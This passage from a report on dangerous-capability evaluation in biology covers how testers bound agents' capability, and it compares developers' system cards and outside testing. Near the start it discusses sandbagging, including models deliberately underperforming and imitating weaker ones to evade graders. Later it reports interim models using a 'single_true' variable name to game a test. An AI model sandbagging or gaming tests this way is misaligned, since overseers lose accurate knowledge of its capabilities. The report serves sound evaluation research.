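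It is unclear whether any of these methods would work on a long biological analysis. Supervised training needs correct examples, and one example for a BixBench3 task could be a run of several hundred turns. If no expert or model can do the task, there may be no correct examples. However, Jang and colleagues recovered a hidden programming ability using a smaller model's best work, so the examples need not come from a stronger model.

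None of these experiments involved a long biological analysis or showed a released model deliberately underperforming on a biology task. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about their situation, but this does not show that the models could hold back successfully.

Developers also look for sandbagging in their own tests. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version of the model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This could catch a model that writes that it intends to do badly, but it would probably miss one that imitates a weaker model as well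 as Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers did.

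## How evaluators can bound capability from below and above

Even after repairing the grader and dealing with refusals, a tester can only bound $C(A)$, the best true success rate in the set $A$ of configurations open to a user, because nobody can try every configuration. A lower bound needs just one good configuration, since the true success rate $S(c)$ of any configuration $c$ in $A$ satisfies $S(c)\le C(A)$. An upper bound is much harder to establish because it must hold for every configuration in the set, including ones that nobody has built yet.

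### A procedure for the lower bound

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a skilled bioinformatician could do with an agent on RNA analyses like the worm task. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the user and the configurations open to them. The bioinformatician might have any public model, framework and free software, $500 per analysis and a week to wait, but no means of retraining a model.
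2. Split the tasks at random into a development set for trying things out and a test set that stays unused until the end. Tasks from the same published study go into the same set, because a fix for one would probably help with the others.
3. Run a plausible configuration on the development tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause.
4. Change the tools, framework, budget or prompt to deal with the most common cause, and run the tasks again.
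5. Repeat until a stopping rule applies. The tester writes the rule down before the first run, for example "stop when three changes in a row have each added less than 2 points, or after 200 hours of work".
6. Run the best configuration on the test set, and report that score with a confidence interval and a list of everything tried on the way.

Without a stopping rule set in advance, a developer who wants a low score can stop testing as soon as the score looks safe, while a company that sells the agent can keep testing until the score looks impressive.

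Trying every combination soon becomes too expensive. Four sets of tools, three frameworks, four budgets and five prompts make 240 configurations. At BixBench3's average of $43 per attempt, one attempt at each of 20 tasks in every configuration would cost about $206,000. A cheaper method is to run all the configurations on a few tasks, drop the worse half, and repeat with the remaining configurations on more tasks. This method can drop a configuration that does well only on long tasks, so the first few tasks should include some long ones.

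The tester also has to repeat the search for each model. Koch and colleagues found rank correlations from −0.27 to 0.99 between pairs of models' task scores on BixBench3, so a task that one model fails may be easy for another.

Development tasks are most useful when some configurations pass them and others fail. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. A tester can leave uninformative tasks out of the development set, but must keep them in the test set if they are part of the work the bound covers.

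Labelling each wrong file is not enough to sort failures by cause, because one early error can spoil several files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. It recommends tracing visible defects back to the first error, then changing the suspected cause to test whether it was responsible. In the RNA analysis, one wrong strand setting could produce a nearly empty count matrix, a short list of changed genes, no pathways and an empty final report. If the tester corrects the setting, reruns the analysis from that point and gets four good files, the setting was the cause. The tester should then rerun the whole task, because the review also found that improvements in one part of a system often do not carry through to the final result.

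A list of failure causes from one benchmark may not fit another. For OmicsBench, Shaked and Nagisetty started with the ten failure labels from BixBench3 and added three, for answers that were too broad, too strict or selected by the wrong criterion. The most common failure for every pair of model and framework was submitting far too many or too few results.

### Why the final score needs new tasks

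Suppose a tester tries 12 configurations that all have a true success rate of 0.40, and scores each on 20 independent runs. Some will do better than others by luck. If $F(k)$ is the probability that one configuration has at most $k$ successes, the expected score of the best one is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=0}^{19}\left(1-F(k)^{12}\right)\approx 0.58.$$

In half of such experiments, at least one configuration scores 60% or more. The tester would report a capability of about 58% and credit the winning configuration with a gain of 18 points, although all 12 are equally good.

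On new tasks, the winner would average 40% again. If it succeeds in 40 of 100 new independent runs, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its true success rate is about 32%. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that $C(A)$ is at least 32%. This holds even if the tester didn't pick the best configuration in $A$, because the best one does at least as well as any other in $A$.

The interval has to account for both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Shaked and Nagisetty treat their 97 tasks as a sample from a larger population, so they average the three runs of each task before calculating the interval. They found that scores varied little between runs of the same task, but tasks differed greatly in difficulty. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for true scores across tasks and 0.10 for repeated runs of one task, running each task three times instead of once narrows the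 interval by 7%, while tripling the number of tasks instead would narrow it by 42%.

A test set from the same benchmark can still give too high a score. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes frameworks that language models built around a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, to answer questions about what other people believe. The best frameworks turned the text into a table of beliefs and worked out the answer with fixed rules that relied on regularities in how the benchmark phrased its questions. Unused questions from that benchmark have the same regularities, so testing on them would not expose the problem. In biology, a framework could similarly depend on the way BixBench3 lists its required files. A few test tasks from another source would show whether the gain carries over.

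Publishing the full details of the best configuration for a hazardous task could help someone misuse the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. A tester could publish the score and the effort spent, and show the configuration only to trusted reviewers.

### What a run of failures shows

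Suppose an agent fails in all 20 of 20 independent runs. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{20}$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139.$$

A success rate as high as 13.9% is therefore still compatible with the result. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success, which is enough for a user who can recognise a right answer. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 failures in a row and cost about $12,900 at BixBench3's average price.

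The limit applies only to the tasks and configuration tested. Twenty runs of one task give no limit on the success rate for other tasks. Twenty different tasks give a limit on the average success rate, but if one kind of task makes up 5% of the population, an agent that always solves that kind and fails the rest would still score zero in 36% of such tests. The same model might also succeed half the time in a better configuration.

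*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because no principled method can show that elicitation was as good as possible. In its cybersecurity example, after Project Naptime introduced a new framework, a model could exploit 71% of the vulnerabilities in a test on its first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Shah and colleagues cite the Naptime work for improvements of up to 20-fold on the benchmark it used. *The Singapore Consensus* more cautiously says only that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

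The objection is correct about $S(c)$ for untried configurations. But developers still have to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and they can make stronger arguments than a count of failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify releasing a system, rates such arguments as potentially strong if the model is far below the dangerous level. It cites GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These arguments depend on assumptions that tests can support but not prove.

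### A budget curve that flattens

If more time or tokens no longer raise an agent's score, a user with an even larger budget may not do much better. Suppose an agent scores 20%, 28%, 32% and 34% as the tester keeps doubling its token budget. The gains are 8, 4 and 2 points. If the gains keep halving, all further doublings together would add only 2 more points, putting the ceiling at 36%.

They may not. For example, if matching the reads to the genome takes three hours, the score for the list of pathways stays at zero for every time limit below three hours and then jumps. A plateau at low budgets can also mislead when the work has no such obvious threshold, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 between low and medium reasoning effort on GeneBench-Pro.

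Agents may also leave the extra budget unused. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found that when coding agents got more rounds to revise their work, they mostly left the code unchanged in the later rounds. The curve then flattens because of how the framework uses the budget, and a different framework might use it better. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that a larger budget won't raise the score with the same framework, if the tester has followed the curve well past the time the programs need to run.

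### Fine-tuning on similar tasks

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. If a model still fails after training on tasks like those in the test, a poor prompt is unlikely to be the reason. Fine-tuning is also affordable for many users. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model.

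When a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for this distinction. The amount of training needed is a rough guide to which happened. The sandbagging models that recovered after a single worked example must already have had the ability, whereas a model that needs ten thousand worked analyses has probably learned something new.

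Whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or revealed a hidden one matters less for an upper bound. If users can retrain the model, both kinds of ability count equally. Users who can't retrain it probably couldn't match the fine-tuned score, so a low score is reassuring.

A low score after training is reassuring only if the training worked. The examples may be too few or too unlike the test, and training on flawless analyses could leave an agent worse at recovering from its own mistakes. A tester can check the method by first trying it on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one of the password-locked models. If the method can't recover that ability, its failure to raise scores on the biology tasks is weak evidence that the agent lacks the capability.

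Where correct examples are scarce, a model can sometimes produce its own. In a programming case described by Davidson and colleagues, a model wrote puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers trained the model on the correct ones. This used about 0.04% of the original training computation and improved the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in training computation would have. Biologists rarely have an automatic check, but simulated data sets with known answers, like those in GeneBench-Pro, could provide one.

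### Correct inputs at each step

A tester can also run each step of an analysis separately and give the agent correct files from the steps before it. Let $q_k$ be the chance that the agent gets step $k$ right from correct inputs. Every run that succeeds from start to finish must also get step $k$ right from correct inputs, so if the agent has no other route to the answer,

$$P(\text{whole analysis right})\le\min(q_1,q_2,\dots,q_n).$$

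If the agent's success rates on the three stages of the RNA analysis are 90%, 80% and 30%, it can complete the whole analysis at most 30% of the time. It could reach that limit if the runs that pass the hardest stage also pass the other two. Multiplying the rates gives 22%, but this is correct only if the stages succeed independently.

This method is especially useful for hazardous tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that evaluators may be unable to run such tasks from end to end for ethical or cost reasons. Evaluators could instead test harmless versions of individual steps, but the bound then also depends on how closely those versions resemble the real steps.

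The assumption that no other route exists often fails. An agent that can't match reads to the genome could download someone else's count matrix or use a program such as Salmon or kallisto, which estimates gene activity without a full match. A strict grader causes a similar problem, because a file can fail for not matching a published one and still be good enough for the next step, as some probably did on BixBench3. The tester needs to know whether the agent could continue from the file it produced.

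The supplied files can also lower the score if their format is unfamiliar. An agent that receives a count matrix has to work out what the columns mean, which it would already know if it had made the matrix itself. The measured $q_k$ would then be too low, and so would the bound.

Picking the weakest step biases the estimated success rate downward, just as picking the best configuration biases it upward. If seven steps all have a true rate of 40% and the tester runs each 20 times, the lowest measured rate will average about 26%. To keep the overall risk of error at 5%, the tester can allow each step a risk of 0.05/7. With zero successes in 20 runs at one step, the upper limit for the whole analysis is 21.9% instead of 13.9%.

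OmicsBench comes close to this design but does not provide the bound, because the agent continues from its own files, which may be wrong. BixBench3 has most of what such a test needs, because its grader holds a published file for each required output. However, Koch and colleagues report only runs that start from the raw data.

### A safety margin from past gains

New methods may improve a model after its release, so a developer can require the model to score well below the dangerous level. The developer can use past improvements to estimate how large this margin should be.

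Davidson and colleagues made the best-known early estimate. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training computation that would have raised performance as much. They applied this to 14 examples from published papers, including these:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
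| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 times higher |
| Running a model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times higher |

Most of the gains were above 5, so Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers apply safeguards at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous. Shah and colleagues describe setting such a buffer either as an amount of effective training computation or as a number of months.

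To apply the figures, suppose a developer's model scores 20%, the dangerous level is 50%, and each tenfold increase in training computation has added 15 points on these tasks. An improvement worth 20 times the computation would add $15\times\log_{10}20\approx 19.5$ points and bring the model to about 40%. A second improvement of the same size would bring it to about 59%, past the dangerous level, if the gains add up in full. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvements add when combined.

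The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Some figures assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, which gave a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high figure may mean only that extra training did little for that task. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks on which their method did well, which would make a margin based on those benchmarks too large.

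The figures also come from models from 2023 or earlier. Later estimates hold the model fixed and report gains in points instead of computation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from a framework it built itself, and about 31 from frameworks that stronger models built for it on one platform. Those questions were not about biology, and the baseline had no framework. In biology, the results described earlier range from almost nothing, when Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed frameworks on OmicsBench, to 23 points for Opus 4.5 in LatchBio's framework and over 73 for the weakest agent with gget virus. Because the range is so wide, a developer should take the margin from similar tasks and a similar starting point. If the test already used the best available framework and tools, the larger gains are a poor guide to how much more the agent could gain.

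A margin can also shrink without anyone training a new model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* points out that developers mostly reassess a model after training events, such as the end of a training run, and can therefore miss gains from a new framework. It proposes testing the same model with increasingly capable frameworks. The first has no tools, and later ones let the agent run tests, then search for code, and finally write tools and keep them for later. By repeating the last stage whenever a much better framework appears, testers can see how much of the margin is left.

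Margins will become harder to maintain as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as weak for future systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

### Comparing the score with what people achieve

Testers sometimes estimate what an agent adds by having people do the tasks with and without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks with either several language models or only the internet.

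The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

The time limit was 13 hours for the longest task set, Long-Form Virology, and 1.5 to 6 hours for the others. The models did not help on Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. The study therefore does not show that novices with language models need, or benefit from, 13 hours.

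On some task sets, the models did better without the novices:

| Task set | Experts | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.325 | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | Not stated | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.310 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not stated | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

On the molecular biology test, the models' score was nearly double the novices'. The novices could have copied each question into a model and submitted its answer, so users can under-elicit a model just as testers can. The size of this gap is uncertain because the models' scores in the first two rows seem to be those of the best model, which a novice would not have known in advance. On the pathogen test, where the study gives the average for all models, the novices did just as well as the models.

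The novices did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But they used only 18 of the exam's questions, and they stopped collecting data early because some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online.

The novices may have scored lower partly because they trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' output, and those who deferred to it more tended to score higher. Deferring helps only when the model is usually right, so it could hurt performance on tasks where models do badly.

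The scores of novices working with a model are best treated as a lower bound on what such users can do, because they may improve with practice. The non-programmers in the study were mostly paid staff with no bonus for right answers, and a determined user would probably try harder. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. A model's score when working alone is not an upper bound for a person working with it, because the person can notice mistakes, supply missing files or switch to another model after a refusal. A tester who wants the best lower bound should measure both the model alone and novices using it, then check the higher score on new tasks.

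Comparisons with experts need equal conditions. In this study, the assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 1.5 hours on tests such as the pathogen test. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

### How much effort is enough

A common standard is that testers should put in at least as much effort as the people they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses this as one criterion for scoring developers' policies, and gave 75% on it to the policy quoted earlier, which links elicitation to attackers' resources.

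There is a good argument that the effort of a single likely attacker is too low a standard, because that attacker benefits from other people's work. A tester may have a few weeks before a release, while users have months or years afterwards and share what they find. Once somebody publishes a better framework, it belongs to $A$ for everybody who can download it, including people who could never have built it.

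Shah and colleagues doubt that any such standard can settle the matter. They write that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so "there is no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. They consider putting in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, but call this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety.

No amount of effort completes the search for better elicitation methods, but a tester can still judge when more effort is unlikely to change the decision. Suppose safeguards become necessary once a model scores 50%. If the model scores 12% and the last 100 hours of work added 1 point, another 100 hours will probably not matter. If it scores 45%, another 100 hours could matter, and the developer might do better to add the safeguards than to pay for more testing.

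Testers can also make up for limited time by giving themselves advantages that an attacker would lack. Shah and colleagues recommend this for testing safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. The testers might, for example, get full knowledge of the defences or face weaker ones. In a capability test, the equivalent would be a model that does not refuse, correct inputs for the hardest step, or hints from an expert. If the agent still fails with all of these, that is better evidence of inability than a longer search with ordinary prompts would provide. If it succeeds, the testers can remove the advantages one at a time to find out which ones it needs, then judge whether the likely attacker could obtain them.

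## What developers and institutes report about elicitation

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It is often the only place where outsiders can see how the developer tested the model's biology skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both describe such tests, but differ in how much they disclose about the configurations:

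| | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version, with the highest score reported | Released model, plus a helpful-only version for some tests |
| Tools | Python libraries and a graphics processor in the two newest tests | Differ by test, and include Python, web search and biological models |
| Framework | Not named | "Scaffolding" mentioned but not described |
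| Time and tokens | 2 hours and 1 million tokens, or 24 hours and 2 million, in the two newest tests | Not stated |
| Attempts | Eight per condition in the two newest tests | Not stated |
| Human baseline | 57 participants on one test, virology experts on another | 12 to 36 experts on each of three tests |
| Threshold | Stated for each test | Stated for each test |
| Warning about low scores | Elicitation is "challenging and error-prone" even for experts | Scores are "a lower bound" |

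For three older tests, Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards and says it changed only what was needed to keep the tools working. This makes successive models easier to compare, but a framework written for an older model may not suit a newer one. Any such mismatch probably had little effect on the safety decision, because Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold.

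OpenAI says it tried various prompts and frameworks "where relevant", but doesn't say which of them produced each score. Readers therefore can't tell whether a score came from the first configuration it tried or the best of many.

Government institutes contribute little to these biology results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on red teaming (trying to get dangerous help from a model) with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For Opus 5, the UK's AI Security Institute tested cybersecurity and alignment. Anthropic used only automated tests for biology on that model.

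### The same test in two setups

Both developers use a test from Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Gene therapies use this virus to carry DNA into cells.

Anthropic gave Opus 5 a set of 1,000 unpublished variants and a powerful graphics processor, but no measured examples or internet access. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen working variant gets a higher predicted probability than a faulty one. Anthropic considers the result notable if the model, using only its own reasoning, beats a simple application of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Opus 5 did so.

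OpenAI asked Astra to rank 1,100 variants after giving it 5,000 other measured variants to learn from, data computed with a protein model, and web search. The machine it worked on had only ordinary processors. Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the measured ranking, above ESM-2's 0.288 but below the threshold of 0.600. Anthropic's model also beat ESM-2, but Anthropic recorded that result as a notable capability, while OpenAI recorded Astra's as a score below the threshold.

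It is unclear whether a graphics processor would have helped Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so both models may have reached the limit of what the data or the machine allowed. Running the test with and without a graphics processor would show which one was the limit. Anthropic's version includes a similar comparison, giving the model ESM-2 in one condition and different sets of training data in others.

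*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) finds similar problems in tests of whether models help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The results are hard to compare because the tests differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with, and how they turn scores into decisions.

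### Anthropic's computational biology tasks

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included six "short-horizon computational biology tasks", which the company developed with Faculty.ai. The tasks tested multi-step analysis and design related to pathogens. Anthropic provided bioinformatics programs and protein-prediction tools in a prepared environment, and the models had to search large databases and fix their own errors. Graders gave partial credit, so a model could earn points with an unexpected method.

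Outside partners helped set two score thresholds for each task, a "lower bound" and an "upper bound". A model that stayed below the lower bound counted as lacking the capability. Specialists from Anthropic and Faculty.ai also read many of the transcripts.

On four of the six tasks, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all scored clearly below the lower mark. On another task, half of the attempts by the two Claude 4 models exceeded that mark. If attempts are independent, a user who makes three has an 88% chance that at least one will exceed the mark, but still has to recognise it. Anthropic also found that models could earn very high scores on some tasks by searching the literature or recalling known results. It concluded that both Claude 4 models were still far from substantially speeding up this kind of work.

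Models were better elicited on these tasks than on another test in the same card, which used four parts of LAB-Bench. Anthropic set that test's threshold at human performance by "a well-elicited model" on all four parts, but gave the models no search or bioinformatics tools. Opus 4 matched or exceeded people on three parts and fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. The missing tools could have changed whether Opus 4 met the threshold only if they would have helped with figures, and the test could not show whether they would.

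The card also gives a reason for not always reporting the best attempt. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, or 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the lower figure more faithful because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That reasoning is sound for an attacker who cannot check answers, but a team able to test several could do better than 0.45.

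Anthropic kept the computational biology tasks in its cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Opus 4.5 card also has a separate section of bioinformatics evaluations. The section headings of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview no longer name the computational biology tasks. That card instead groups its automated tests by threat, with CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. By July, the automated tests for novel weapons were the virus-shell test and another Dyno test, on designing RNA.

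In the RNA test, the model receives sequences with measured scores but no explanation of what the scores mean. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. The data are unpublished, which avoids the leaks that affected the older tasks. The 57 human participants are also a good comparison because they worked under a similar time limit. Anthropic reports a limit of two to three hours for them and two hours of tool use for the model. On average, Opus 5 did better than 75% of the participants but worse than the best one.

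A two-hour limit is suitable for comparing a model with people, but probably too short for finding out what it could do for a well-funded team. Anthropic therefore added a 24-hour condition with twice the tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Because the time, tokens and examples all changed together, this condition can't show which of them affected the score. The new tests also cover a narrower range of skills, namely prediction and design from supplied data, whereas the old tasks also required the model to find information in databases and combine several programs.

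### How a score becomes a safety decision

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological capability. A model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful help with known severe threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or do all the work without human intervention. OpenAI identifies skills that a model probably needs to reach a threshold, chooses tests of those skills, and sets a mark for each test. It calls the marks "indicative" and considers the results together instead of applying a fixed formula.

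For the High threshold, it uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On three of them, the mark is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, the mark is the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer was right.

| Test | Mark | Astra, refusals as failures | Astra, refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
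| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra probably could have reached 80% on the tacit knowledge test if it had not refused some questions. The test's 60 questions and the two scores imply that it got 38 right and did not fully answer 16. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%, and it got 38 of the 44 questions it fully answered right.

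OpenAI calls the score that counts refusals as successes a "conservative upper bound", but it accounts only for refusals, and the model might score higher with another prompt or more reasoning. Astra beat the expert baseline on unpublished protocols but fell short of it on published ones, the reverse of what one would expect from a model trained on the literature. Different experts set the two baselines, which may explain the reversal, but a fault in the elicitation or the grading could also explain it.

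OpenAI concluded from these results that it should treat Astra as High and apply the corresponding safeguards. Under-elicitation could not have changed that decision, because higher scores would have led to the same conclusion. It could have changed the decision about the Critical threshold, where Astra fell short on all four tests:

| Test | Mark | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
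| Virus-shell assembly | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not stated |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Virus–host interaction | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on one, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and says it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

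OpenAI also warns that more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different framework could bring out more capability than its tests did. If the scores are only lower bounds, scoring below the marks does not show that Astra's capability is below them. The safety decision also needs an argument that no relevant user could get Astra to reach those marks.

To make that argument, a report would have to identify the users and show how the score changed with the budget, how many configurations the testers tried, and how the model did after further training on similar tasks. The testers would also have to state in advance what result would change the conclusion. OpenAI has some evidence on further training from an older model, GPT-5.5, which it trained further to make GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The resulting model did better on beneficial biology tasks, often with fewer tokens, and still fell below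 the Critical threshold. This evidence is useful, although the training was for beneficial work and a determined attacker might choose other examples.

Astra's low score on a test that OpenAI has since retired is hard to interpret. The model had to identify which of five protein designs bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that only one does. Both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and a mark of 30%. Picking one design at random each time would be right 20% of the time. If the test accepts a single correct choice as a success, Astra must usually have chosen none or several, and its score may reflect its guess about how many designs bind more than its knowledge of proteins.

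The same test could also overstate ability. OpenAI found that some interim model versions used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many designs bind, and it cites this as an important reason for retiring the test.

### A decision that went beyond the scores

Opus 5 did about as well on the automated tests as the more closely guarded Mythos 5, so Anthropic could not use low scores to place Opus 5 below its CB-2 threshold. It relied partly on a small experiment in which an agent had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project without help. The goal was 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a very similar one.

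Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. One run gave up on the second half of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Anthropic attributes the failures to Opus 5's habit of checking its own work at length, and concludes that the model is less useful than Mythos 5 for complex research.

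Three runs are weak evidence for this. If both models had an even chance of delivering all 30 designs in any run, this pattern would occur one time in eight. The comparison also places Opus 5 below the threshold only if Mythos 5 is below it.

The experiment also doesn't reflect how the users described in the threshold would work with a model. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team using it could do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Such a team would probably notice an agent that had been silent for an hour, and could restart it or tell it to stop checking. In a cybersecurity test of Opus 5, Anthropic added a condition in which the framework prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised its average progress from 9.62 to 10.14 steps out of 16. A similar prompt might have rescued the silent run, but would not necessarily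 have stopped the excessive checking.

Anthropic's interpretation is also reasonable. The threshold concerns scarce expertise, and part of a specialist's expertise is knowing which checks are worth doing. If the team has to supply that judgement, the model has not replaced the specialist. Repeating the experiment with a competent supervisor who is not a specialist would test this directly.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to the threshold itself. Anthropic's earlier definition concerned significant help to threat actors in general, while the newer one requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. thezvi argues that this is strictly harder to meet and weakens the company's policy. The change also makes under-elicitation harder to rule out, because a test now has to show how the model performs when a capable team uses it on a long project.

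### Outside testers

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tests some of OpenAI's models before release. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it had access to several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one.

Outside testers may have little time, however. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the provider's biological filters switched off. The model did well on every test and beat every expert score on the question sets, but SecureBio considered the strong performance on the agent tasks less conclusive. A week is enough to run a fixed set of questions but leaves little time to improve an agent's tools and framework between runs.

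Astra's score on the same virology troubleshooting test depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reports 55.8% if refusals count as failures and 63.1% if they count as successes, which works out to about 60% if they are left out. SecureBio left them out and reported 57.8% for a pre-release version. Opus 5 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test under Anthropic's rule of taking the highest score from any snapshot, so which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

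Astra also scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's World-Class Bio test, at 61.6% against 67.6%. But when agents had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance and Sol reached 69% on the same six tasks. A tester who used only questions could have missed Astra's advantage as an agent.

### What the reports leave out

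*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three developers' reports against STREAM, a list of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, then all three authors settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

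Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the summary were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met. No report met the other seven, which include giving a full account of elicitation and stating the conditions under which the developer would reject its conclusion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

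Reed and colleagues give an example of how question format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on virology questions with a single correct choice. In the harder version, where a model must select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours Gemini. In its November 2025 report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google explains how it identifies situations in which the model could help attackers. This helps define the relevant users, but readers also need to know what the testers gave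 the model.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what developers disclose about their tests. An entry that matches OpenAI's tests gives "maximum verbosity", a setting for the length of the model's answers, as an example of an elicitation detail. Longer answers might score higher, but the setting does not show which tools, what budget or how many attempts the model had.

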